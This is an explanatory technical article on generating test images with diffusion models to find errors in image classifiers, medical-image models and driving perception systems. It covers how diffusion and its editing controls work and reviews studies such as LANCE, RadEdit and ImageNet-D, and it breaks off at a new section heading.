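# Testing image classifiers and perception systems with images made by diffusion models

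## What is a generated test image, and how does a diffusion model make one?

A generated test image is a picture that one machine-learning model makes or alters so that a tester can find errors in another model. The model under test may be an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes; an object detector, which also marks where objects are; or the part of a driving system that works from camera images. Since 2023, many testers have made these pictures with diffusion models, the type of model behind Stable Diffusion and other text-to-image programs. A diffusion model can produce a nearly photographic image from a written description or change part of a real photograph.

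ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers, includes a photograph of huskies pulling a sled over snow, labelled "dog sled". *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to replace the huskies with schnauzers, and a classifier that had labelled the original correctly got the edited image wrong. The correct label is still "dog sled", so the breed should not matter. By comparing the two answers, the tester hopes to learn whether it does, and so what the classifier relies on when it is right.

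### Gaps in fixed test sets, and the missing answer

Classifiers are usually measured by the share of images they label correctly in a test set, a collection of labelled photographs kept out of their training. Prabhu and colleagues object that this single figure treats all errors alike, and that test sets contain few rare objects and even fewer rare combinations of objects. A fixed collection can't cover every combination. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, but ten breeds of dog, ten backgrounds and five kinds of light alone give 500 ways to photograph a dog sled. Researchers have built harder collections of unusual images, but these aren't adapted to the classifier being tested, and different classifiers may fail on different images.

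A generator can supply the missing combination on request, but it can't guarantee the correct label. ImageNet photographs have labels because people looked at them. A new image has none, and a tester with thousands of new images would rather not look at each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever provides the correct answer for a test. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to start from an image with a known label, change it a little, and assume that the label still applies. When there is no starting image, the tester takes the label from the prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of a dog sled", the tester assumes that the image shows a dog sled and marks the classifier accordingly.

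That assumption can fail because the image no longer shows anything relevant to the task. Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". Ordinary programs can often check their own inputs, as when a square-root routine rejects a negative number, but an animal classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size and will return the name of an animal even if the image shows a car. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism. An image of a team of schnauzers hauling a sled may look absurd but still be valid.

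The assumption that an edit preserves the label can also fail when the image is valid. Suppose the generator replaces the dogs in a picture of a dog sled with schnauzers and also removes the sled. People would recognise the result as a picture of schnauzers, which is an ImageNet class, but the label "dog sled" would no longer be correct. In driving, the label is an action, such as a steering command. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows an edited scene in which a straight road now bends to the left, so the original steering command is wrong for the edited image.

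Let $y$ be the label that the test expects, $f(x')$ the answer of the model under test on the generated image $x'$, and $h(x')$ the label that people would give the image, if they would give one at all. An automatic test reports a failure whenever $f(x') \neq y$, but the failure is a true one only if $h(x') = y$. If the generator has changed the image's correct label and the classifier gives the new one, then $f(x') = h(x') \neq y$, and the test wrongly counts the generator's mistake as a classifier failure. The test can also miss a failure, when the classifier gives the old label for an image that it no longer fits. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows three handwritten digits that a classifier misreads. Only the first, which is still plainly the 9 it should be, gives the tester information about the classifier.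 The second has turned into a different digit, and the third is not a digit at all.

### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models work because it is easy to ruin a picture by adding noise, and a neural network can learn to remove that noise a little at a time. The idea dates from 2015. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a version that was simple enough, and worked well enough, for later image generators to build on.

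The ruining needs no learning. Ho and colleagues take a training picture $x_0$, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and over 1,000 steps shrink it slightly and add Gaussian noise, that is, an independent random number for every pixel value. The variance of the noise added at step $t$ is $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the picture at any of them:

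$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$. On this schedule, after 100 steps the picture has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. After 500 steps the weights are roughly 0.28 and 0.96. After 1,000 steps the picture's weight is below 0.01, so almost only noise remains.

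Training then consists of a guessing exercise. The programmer draws a picture, a step $t$ and some noise, mixes them by the formula, and has the network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimate the noise from the mixture. The penalty is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The underlying theory gives the error at each noise level a different weight. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which shifts training toward the heavily noised and therefore harder cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better.

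To make a new picture, the trained network runs the process backwards from a sheet of random noise $x_T$. Each step removes part of the noise that the network predicts, rescales the remainder, and adds back a small dose of fresh noise $z$ (none at the final step):

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise in the current picture, $k_t = \beta_t/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is the fraction of the predicted noise that the step removes, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of new noise the step adds.

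The network subtracts only part of its predicted noise at each step because subtracting it all at once would produce a blurred image. Many pictures are possible from near-total noise, and the best single guess is an average of them. After a small step, there is slightly more picture to go on, so the next guess is sharper. The broad layout settles in the early steps and the fine texture in the later ones. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, and a tester who records the random draws can reproduce an image exactly.

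Running diffusion on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and that making 50,000 images took about five days. Their solution was to compress the picture first. An encoder network turns it into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent vector. Diffusion takes place entirely on those numbers, and a decoder network then turns the finished block back into pixels in a single pass. The space of all such blocks is called the latent space. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, a 512-by-512 colour picture, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a block of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers.

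The compression loses some information. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' own description of the program, lists the lossy autoencoder among its limitations. When a tester edits only the dogs, the sled and the snow still pass through the encoder and decoder, which may alter small details the tester didn't mean to change.

### How the text gets in, and how much it counts

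So far the network produces some picture, of nothing in particular. To bring in a prompt, Stable Diffusion passes the words through the text half of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures which texts go with which images. The result is a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Inside the denoising network, layers of what engineers call cross-attention let every region of the latent image draw on that list. Each region yields a query $Q$, each piece of text yields a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer outputs

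$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. In words, each region receives a blend of the text values, weighted by how well the region's query matches each key. The noise prediction now depends on the text as well, and becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, with $z_t$ for the noised latent and $c$ for the encoded prompt.

On its own, a diffusion network tends to follow its prompt only loosely. An early remedy, classifier guidance, trains a separate image classifier and, at every denoising step, adjusts the image to raise the classifier's score for the wanted class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises two objections. The extra classifier has to learn from noisy images, so a ready-made one won't work. Worse, adjusting an image to raise a classifier's score resembles an adversarial attack, which fools a classifier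 without improving the image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) adds that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the class right. These concerns matter for testing because some methods deliberately guide images using the output of the classifier being tested.

Classifier-free guidance does without the extra model. During training, the programmer sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one (for 10% of the examples in later versions of Stable Diffusion 1), so that a single network learns to denoise both with a text and without. At each step of generation it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

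$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula reduces to the plain prediction with text, and above 1 it pushes the image further towards the prompt than the network would go by itself. The price in computing is two runs of the network per step. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = s-1$, which is worth knowing before comparing scales between papers.)

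The larger drawback of guidance is that it reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured this effect on 128-by-128 ImageNet pictures with two scores, FID and the Inception score, which rises when a standard classifier recognises the images confidently. Without guidance, their model had an FID of 7.27 and an Inception score of 82. A little guidance, $s=1.3$, improved both, to 2.43 and 158. At $s=5$, the Inception score rose to 421 but FID worsened to 21.53, because the pictures had become clearer examples of their classes but more like one another. Strong guidance also tended to saturate the colours.

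A high scale makes an image more likely to match its label, but it favours the typical, easy pictures that a test set already has. Lowering the scale gives more unusual images with more doubtful labels. CompVis uses a scale of 7.5 in its examples, whereas Maryam and colleagues, searching for images that classifiers get wrong, set it to 3.5 for their starting images and 1.4 while altering them. Failure rates from two studies with such different settings are not really comparable, even if both used the same generator.

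### Five ways to control the picture

Prompting is the simplest control. The generator starts from pure noise with only text to guide it, and small changes in wording can change the image a lot. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, note that "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may produce very different cats. If a classifier gets one right and the other wrong, the cause may be the colour, the pose or the background. Prompting works well for making many new images of a class under some condition, but poorly for comparing two images that should differ in only one way.

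Partial re-noising starts from an existing image. The tester adds noise up to some intermediate level and lets the model denoise from there, usually with a new prompt. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *SDEdit* to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic scenes. They measure the starting noise level on a scale from 0, which leaves the input unchanged, to 1, which erases it. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the original, and they found that 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. That range comes from painted strokes. A photograph is already realistic, so the tester needs only enough noise to make the desired change, and adding more increases the risk that the image no longer matches its label, with no benefit.

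With inpainting, the tester draws a mask $m$ over the part of the picture to keep and lets the model repaint the rest. *RePaint* (2022) does this with an ordinary diffusion model and no further training. At every denoising step the program takes the kept region from the real photograph, noised to the matching level, takes the other region from the model's own output, and joins them:

$$x_{t-1} = m\odot a + (1-m)\odot b$$

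Here $a$ is the photograph with its added noise, $b$ is the model's output, and $m$ is 1 in the region to keep and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The two regions come from different sources and may not fit together, so the program adds noise back and repeats the step several times until they do. At the last step the kept region comes out unchanged, as *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) explains for images from a particle detector. With a generator that works in latent space, this guarantee is weaker, for the reason already given, unless the program pastes the original pixels back. The method is well suited to testing driving systems. Baresi and colleagues use a mask to keep the road, whose exact outline their driving simulator provides, and repaint everything around it.

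Instruction editing replaces the description of a picture with a command, such as "make it afternoon". As the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) puts the difference, one user writes "Remove the hat" where another would have to describe the whole puppy. The generator has to learn this skill, and examples of pictures before and after an edit are scarce, so Brooks and colleagues manufactured them. They wrote 700 sample edits by hand, trained the language model GPT-3 on these to produce some 450,000 more, and had Stable Diffusion draw the two pictures for each. The resulting editor works on real photographs and has two guidance scales, one for the input image $I$ and one for the instruction $c$:

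$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\big[\epsilon_\theta(I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + s_T\big[\epsilon_\theta(I,c)-\epsilon_\theta(I,\varnothing)\big]$$

A large $s_I$ holds the output close to the original and a large $s_T$ enforces the instruction. On road scenes, Baresi and colleagues show what happens when either goes too high: too much weight on the text deforms the road, and too much on the image leaves the requested season or weather half applied. (They file SDEdit under instruction editing too. It is better kept apart, since it expects a description of the finished picture.)

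The last of the five controls fixes the layout of a picture and leaves its appearance free. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built on Stable Diffusion, takes a second image alongside the prompt. This may be a drawing of the edges in a photograph, a map of distances from the camera, or a segmentation map, which colours each region by what it is, road or sky or car. Zhang and colleagues freeze the original network and attach a trainable copy of its encoding half. If $\mathcal F(x;\Theta)$ is one frozen block of the network and $c$ is now the encoded layout, the combined block computes

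$$y = \mathcal F(x;\Theta) + \mathcal Z_2\big(\mathcal F(x+\mathcal Z_1(c);\,\Theta_{\text{copy}})\big)$$

The connecting layers $\mathcal Z_1$ and $\mathcal Z_2$ start with all their weights at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, and the generator works as it did before the layers were attached, so training cannot damage what it already does well. Zhang and colleagues found that the generated images did not follow the layout for thousands of training steps, then abruptly began to, usually before step 10,000.

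A segmentation map is also useful to testers because it records what each region is meant to show, so it can serve as the expected answer. However, the generated image may not match the map. ControlNet must also be trained on a set of images that are each paired with a matching control signal, which is hard to assemble for failures that nobody has seen yet. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, regard this requirement as ControlNet's main limit for testing.

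These controls combine freely. After inpainting, for example, the new surroundings may clash with the old road, so Baresi and colleagues also try partly re-noising the whole picture and denoising it again, using an edge map from the original to keep the road in place. This makes the picture more coherent, but it can also change the road, which inpainting alone had left untouched.

### Other generators, older and newer

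Before diffusion models, testers mostly used variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them from nearby codes. A GAN trains one network to make images and another to distinguish them from real ones. GANs usually produced more realistic images, but they were hard to train and tended to produce only a narrow range of images.

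Most of the founding experiments in this kind of testing used some version of Stable Diffusion, and commercial generators have since become much more capable. OpenAI released its latest on 4 November 2026, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (Journal du Net, 2026) compared OpenAI's previous model with a leading rival in September and found that neither won every test. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a trial with thirteen production professionals that also included Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2. It reports that the old signs of a generated image, such as broken anatomy or four objects where the prompt asked for five, are becoming less common among the best models. That should mean fewer plainly invalid test images, but it doesn't show whether the images have flaws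 too faint for a professional to notice, and a classifier may still react to those.

Some image generators don't use diffusion. Autoregressive models build a picture as a sequence of pieces and predict each piece from those before it. In 2021 Rombach and colleagues thought the heavy compression these models needed limited their performance, but *Native-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) cites a paper titled *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*. Testers can also use prompts and editing instructions with autoregressive models, but they can't use partial re-noising, because a purely autoregressive model has no denoising to interrupt. Even with a diffusion model, a tester who can reach it only through a company's interface can't access the noise or the latent vector, so methods that alter these still need a generator the tester can download and run.

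## How can one feature of a real photograph be changed while the rest stays the same?

LANCE needs that kind of access. To replace the huskies with schnauzers without changing the sled, it must find the noise from which Stable Diffusion would regenerate the photograph, and then intervene during generation. It also needs an editable description of the photograph, but ImageNet supplies only class names.

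### Changing one element of a caption

Prabhu and colleagues caption each photo with BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, and require at least 20 words so that there is something to change. A language model then changes one element of the caption: the sentence's subject or object, an adjective, the background (including the weather) or the domain, as when a photo becomes a painting. They trained this language model, a small open one called LLaMA-7B, on about 600 sample edits written by GPT-3.5 turbo.

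To keep the label correct, a text filter scores how close the new words are in meaning to the class name and drops the edit if they are too close, as when "dog" becomes "cat". It also drops edits whose new words mean much the same as the old ones. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 caption edits by hand. The language model had made the requested kind of change in 89% of them, and the filter let through a label-changing edit in 1.6%. The filter missed most of these because the label depended on something the caption didn't mention. For example, one photograph of the class "space bar" shows a typewriter, and the filter allowed "typewriter" to become "painting", which usually wouldn't include a space bar.

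### Finding the noise behind a photograph

A camera made the photograph, so there is no record of the noise that would produce it. Inversion estimates that noise. The standard sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, but a variant called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) adds none. Each sheet of starting noise then leads to exactly one picture, and a program can run the steps backwards, at least approximately. Starting from the encoded photograph $z_0$, it computes

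$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's noise prediction for $z_t$. The fraction is the network's current guess at the clean picture, which the formula mixes with noise again at the next higher level. Every step is slightly wrong, because an exact reversal would need the prediction for $z_{t+1}$, which the program doesn't have yet.

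Without guidance these errors hardly matter. But Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, found that strong guidance, which an edit needs to take effect, magnifies them until the program no longer recovers the original photograph. Their method makes two passes. The first inverts the photograph at a guidance scale of 1 and records the whole path of latent vectors, $z^*_0$ to $z^*_T$. The second denoises from $z^*_T$ at the usual scale of 7.5 and, at each step, adjusts the encoding of the empty caption, $\varnothing_t$, to bring the result back to the recorded path:

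$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\lVert z^*_{t-1} - S(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, c)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is one guided DDIM step, $\bar z_t$ is the latent vector reached so far, and $c$ is the encoded caption. At a scale of 7.5, the guidance formula gives the empty caption's prediction a weight of −6.5, so a small change in that prediction has a large effect. The network and the real caption stay the same, and the caption can still be edited word by word.

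One inversion takes about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and the result can be reused for any number of edits to the same photograph. *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025) reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than 30 times the speed.

### Keeping the layout

Even with the right noise, a changed caption usually gives a differently composed picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, traced the layout to the cross-attention maps, the weights that set how much each region of the picture draws on each word. Their method generates two pictures side by side, one from the old caption and one from the new, and copies maps from the first into the second. If $M_t$ is the old map at step $t$ and $M^*_t$ the new one, the second picture uses

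$$\begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } t \ge \tau\\ M^*_t & \text{if } t < \tau\end{cases}$$

Denoising counts down from $T$ to 1, so the early steps, which set the composition, use the old layout, and the later steps follow the new caption. The region that drew on "huskies" now draws on "schnauzers", so the new dogs appear where the old ones stood. Copying the old maps for too many steps prevents the edit. When Hertz and colleagues tried to turn a bicycle into a car using the old maps at every step, the result was still a bicycle.

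LANCE also copies self-attention maps, which set how regions of the picture draw on one another. A new background calls for less copying than a small change does, so there is no single right setting. The program tries shares of the denoising steps from 40% to 90% and screens the results with CLIP, the model that matches texts to images. Let $\Delta I$ be the difference between CLIP's encodings of the edited and original images, and $\Delta T$ the difference between its encodings of the two captions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

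$$\phi = \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

An image passes if $\phi$ exceeds 0.2, meaning that the picture has changed in roughly the same direction as the caption. (Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as one minus this cosine, but a lower limit of 0.2 makes sense only for the cosine itself.) The edited image must also match the new caption better than the old one. CLIP helps choose the test images and is also one of the four models that Prabhu and colleagues test with them.

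### What happened to accuracy

The experiment used the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, with 50 photographs each. Researchers chose these classes because ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on context to recognise them, so the results are weak evidence about the other 985 classes. From the 750 photographs, LANCE produced 781 edited images that passed its checks. Prabhu and colleagues also tested two comparison sets, one of photographs reconstructed after inversion without an edit, and one of images made after a simpler program replaced a random word of the caption. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's first answer is correct.

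| Model under test | Original photographs | Reconstructed, no edit | Random word replaced | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |

Reconstruction alone barely lowered accuracy, which rules out inversion and decoding as the cause of the drop, though not flaws that arise only when the generator changes something. With this many images, each drop has a standard error of about two percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop, but the results aren't precise enough to rank the four models by robustness. The two sets also contain different mixes of classes. "Swimming cap" yielded more edits than "hockey puck", and its edited images were among the hardest for all the models, so the mix may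 account for part of the drop.

Fifteen outside respondents rated 50 of the edited images. On average, they scored realism 4.2 out of 5 and success in making the requested edit 3.7, and in 95% of cases they found the original label still plausible. If the other 5% of edited images no longer show their label, a classifier that was right about 80% of the time could lose four percentage points of accuracy on those images alone, which would be most of ResNet-50's drop. Fifty images are too few to establish how much of the drop has this cause. Changes of background lowered the models' confidence in the correct class the most, but they also had the lowest score for edit success, 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

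Even so, the edits can suggest which weaknesses to investigate. Grouping similar edits by their effect showed that ResNet-50 was sensitive to the dog's breed in "dog sled" images and to the background colour in "howler monkey" images. When Prabhu and colleagues turned photographs of all 15 classes into paintings, ResNet-50's accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player".

They also list what went wrong with the images. Some captions described things that don't exist, such as a purple howler monkey, or that a still image can't show, as when "photo" became "video". A few pictures came out badly, for example with a limb cropped off. Replacing a typewriter with a stapler removed the space bar that the label referred to. In other cases the generator made changes that the caption didn't specify. When "woman" became "lifeguard", it also altered the person's perceived gender and added muscle,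 and when "people" became "athletes", it altered perceived race. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" also changed the clothes the classifier was supposed to recognise, presumably because the generator had learned which clothes go with which age.

### Two masks for features that occur together

This kind of side effect can ruin a test on medical images. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a chest drain. In the CANDID-PTX collection of X-rays, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier trained on a collection like this may learn to look for the drain, and could then report a pneumothorax in a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain in. Testing for this error requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. But a generator trained on the same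 kind of collection has learned the same association. When Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, used LANCE's method to remove a pneumothorax, the drain disappeared as well.

An ordinary inpainting mask doesn't solve this. If the mask covers only the diseased area and everything else stays frozen, a visible seam can appear at its edge. A larger mask gives the generator room to blend the edit in, but it may take in the drain. RadEdit therefore uses an edit mask, $m_{\text{edit}}$, and a separate keep mask. At each denoising step the noise prediction is

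$$\hat\epsilon = m_{\text{edit}}\odot\tilde\epsilon + (1-m_{\text{edit}})\odot\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the guided prediction, at a high scale of 15. The prompt, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", thus acts only inside the edit mask. After the step, the program puts the original X-ray back inside the keep mask, using a copy at the matching noise level that it stored during the inversion. Whatever lies outside both masks may change a little, without any prompt, so that the picture fits together. The method assumes that the correlated features mostly don't overlap. Where the masks do overlap, the original stays, because the program restores it last.

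Pérez-García and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to study dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. To test pneumothorax classifiers, they made 628 edited X-rays that showed a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such images. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX scored 93.3% on the real test set and 17.9% on the edited images.

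That collapse may have happened because the classifier relied on the drain or because the edits left traces of the disease. To find out which, Pérez-García and colleagues gave the same images to a second classifier, which they had trained on other data to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. It scored 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so most of the edited X-rays must look healthy to a model that can distinguish a pneumothorax from a drain. They attribute the 12-point drop to this classifier's milder reliance on drains, but the experiment can't rule out that imperfect edits caused it.

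A second experiment dealt with differences between hospitals. In one training set, all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source, for instance from the letters that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray. Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of disease from 2,774 of the positive images and left these markers in place. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% because it still called nearly all the edited images positive. A classifier trained on positive and negative images from the same source scored 74.4% on the original test set and 76.0% on the edited images. The first classifier's drop was the largest effect in the study, and it didn't require two separate masks, since the keep mask was everything outside the edit mask.

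The third experiment tested models that trace the outline of the lungs, so the edit had to leave the true outline where it was. Pérez-García and colleagues added a pacemaker, fluid or dense tissue to healthy X-rays, then measured how closely each model's outline overlapped the original using the Dice score, which is 100 for a perfect match. A model trained mostly on healthy patients fell from 97.4 to 85.0 when a pacemaker was added. A model trained on varied patients fell less, from 95.5 to 87.3. The same test also shows how far an editing method shifts the anatomy. After edits that added fluid, the model trained on varied patients scored 93.9 on RadEdit's images but about 80 on those made with LANCE's method.

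RadEdit's masks are expensive because someone with medical training has to draw them. Pérez-García and colleagues tried DiffEdit, which derives a mask from the prompt. Its pneumothorax masks had a Dice score of 18.4 out of 100 against hand-drawn ones, and they often included the drain.

### The same edits for every classifier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, also used masks, but built a fixed test set. They applied 11 changes to 4,352 animal photographs, altering the background or the animal's size, position or orientation. ResNet-50 got 92.69% of the originals right and lost about 13 points when the background changed at random. It lost 21 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the picture and 26 when the shrunken animal was also moved, so the move itself accounts for only about five points.

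They also ran a reconstruction control and called its effect negligible. The effect was one or two points for most models, but CLIP without extra training lost 4.88 points from reconstruction alone, compared with 11.56 when the generator made the background simpler. More than two-fifths of CLIP's apparent sensitivity to plain backgrounds could therefore come from the editing process. LANCE's control had a much smaller effect on the same type of model, at 0.35 points.

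In *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023) used a fixed list of prompts instead of a language model, such as "A [class] in the fog" or "A wooden [class]". They edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs by null-text inversion and tested 24 classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.1% when the weather was changed, to 55.0% when the colour was changed and to 40.0% when the photograph became a drawing. These drops are far larger than LANCE's, but the paper reports neither a reconstruction control nor a human check of the labels. Colour is part of what defines some classes, as the purple howler monkey shows, so some of the 18 points lost to colour may not be due to classifier error. The order of difficulty is more trustworthy than the sizes of the drops, since drawings were the hardest for nearly all the models.

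### What newer editors have changed

Current instruction editors don't need a caption of the original image, inversion or copied attention maps. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to edit a single object or attribute in each image. The editor succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, at a total cost of about 643 yuan. The edited images were for training a model, but the same procedure would also work for producing test images.

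The edits are better too. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) found that replacing the background, LANCE's weakest edit, is now among the easier tasks, and that InstructPix2Pix performs much worse than newer editors. Quality still drops after several edits in a row. *RePair* (2026) audited 800 edited images and texts. Sixty were not fully valid, but only one had a visible artefact, partly because the program had picked the best of three candidates each time. In 21 of the 60, the image editor had rebuilt the whole scene instead of changing one thing.

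Researchers have begun to use these editors to test vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, have the model explain its answer, then change a feature that the explanation cites, such as the colour of a traffic light, and ask the question again. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded consistently in about 60% of cases. Switching between two editors, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, changed its score by only about one point, while switching the language model that picked the features and graded the answers changed it by six to eight.

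*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses Qwen-Image-Edit to remove one object from each image. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one collection and 41.1% from another passed its automatic filters. Three people then judged a sample of 60 pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgements the right object was gone. The test has a reconstruction control like LANCE's, in which the editor is told to change nothing. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than this control did.

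LANCE's inversion and attention maps are outdated as ways to edit everyday photographs, but the checks around them are not. Neither 2026 test involves an ImageNet classifier, so they don't show whether ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop would persist with a better editor. Masks are still used, but for a different purpose. RadEdit's masks restrict the generator while it works, whereas Ding and colleagues let the editor alter anything and then use a mask to check where the changes fell. They accept an image if more than 10% of the pixels inside the target area have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside have. This rejects images in which the whole scene was rebuilt, but it would accept an X-ray from which the editor had also erased the chest drain, because a thin tube covers far less than 30% of the picture.

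## What do images made from a text prompt alone show about a classifier?

LANCE can only test a classifier on scenes close to photographs that already exist. A tester who starts from a prompt needs no photograph and can ask for a bench in a swimming pool, but has no picture of the same bench in a park for comparison. These tests therefore use many images and compare how often a classifier fails on images made from different prompts.

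### Every object against every background

The simplest way to choose the prompts is to list some classes and some conditions, then generate every class under every condition. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects against deliberately varied backgrounds. The 547 conditions were 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which gave 61,811 combinations of class and condition. Typical prompts were "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather". Stable Diffusion 2.1 made the images, and the class named in each prompt became the image's label.

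A label taken from the prompt is wrong if the generator produces an image of something else that shares the class name. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) found that, in a synthetic copy of ImageNet, the generator had produced pictures of a band called Turnstile for the class "turnstile" and pictures of people for "redbone", a breed of hound.

CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the class name that matches it best, remained accurate on the images with strange backgrounds. The largest version in the study, ViT-L/14, scored 95.79% on the images with varied backgrounds, 94.02% on the textures and 93.75% on the materials, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues don't say which classes the ImageNet figure covers, so these scores, about 20 points apart, can't be compared directly. ResNet-101 scored 67.66% on the same ImageNet images, about ten points below its usual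 result on all 1,000 classes, which suggests that the study used a subset of the classes, perhaps the same 113.

Even with matching classes, some gap would be likely. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) cites a recent relabelling of ImageNet's validation set, which found that 11.1% of the labels are wrong and a further 30% of the photographs show several labelled objects. The prompt "A backpack in the wheat field" is more likely to produce an image with one obvious backpack. CLIP may also have had an advantage because Stable Diffusion uses the same type of text encoder.

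A plain prompt mostly produces typical examples, which are easy to classify. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used Google's Imagen to make pictures from prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of the generated flies and 0.11% of the generated Persian cats, compared with 8% and 16% of ImageNet's photographs of the same two classes.

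### What happens when only the failures are kept

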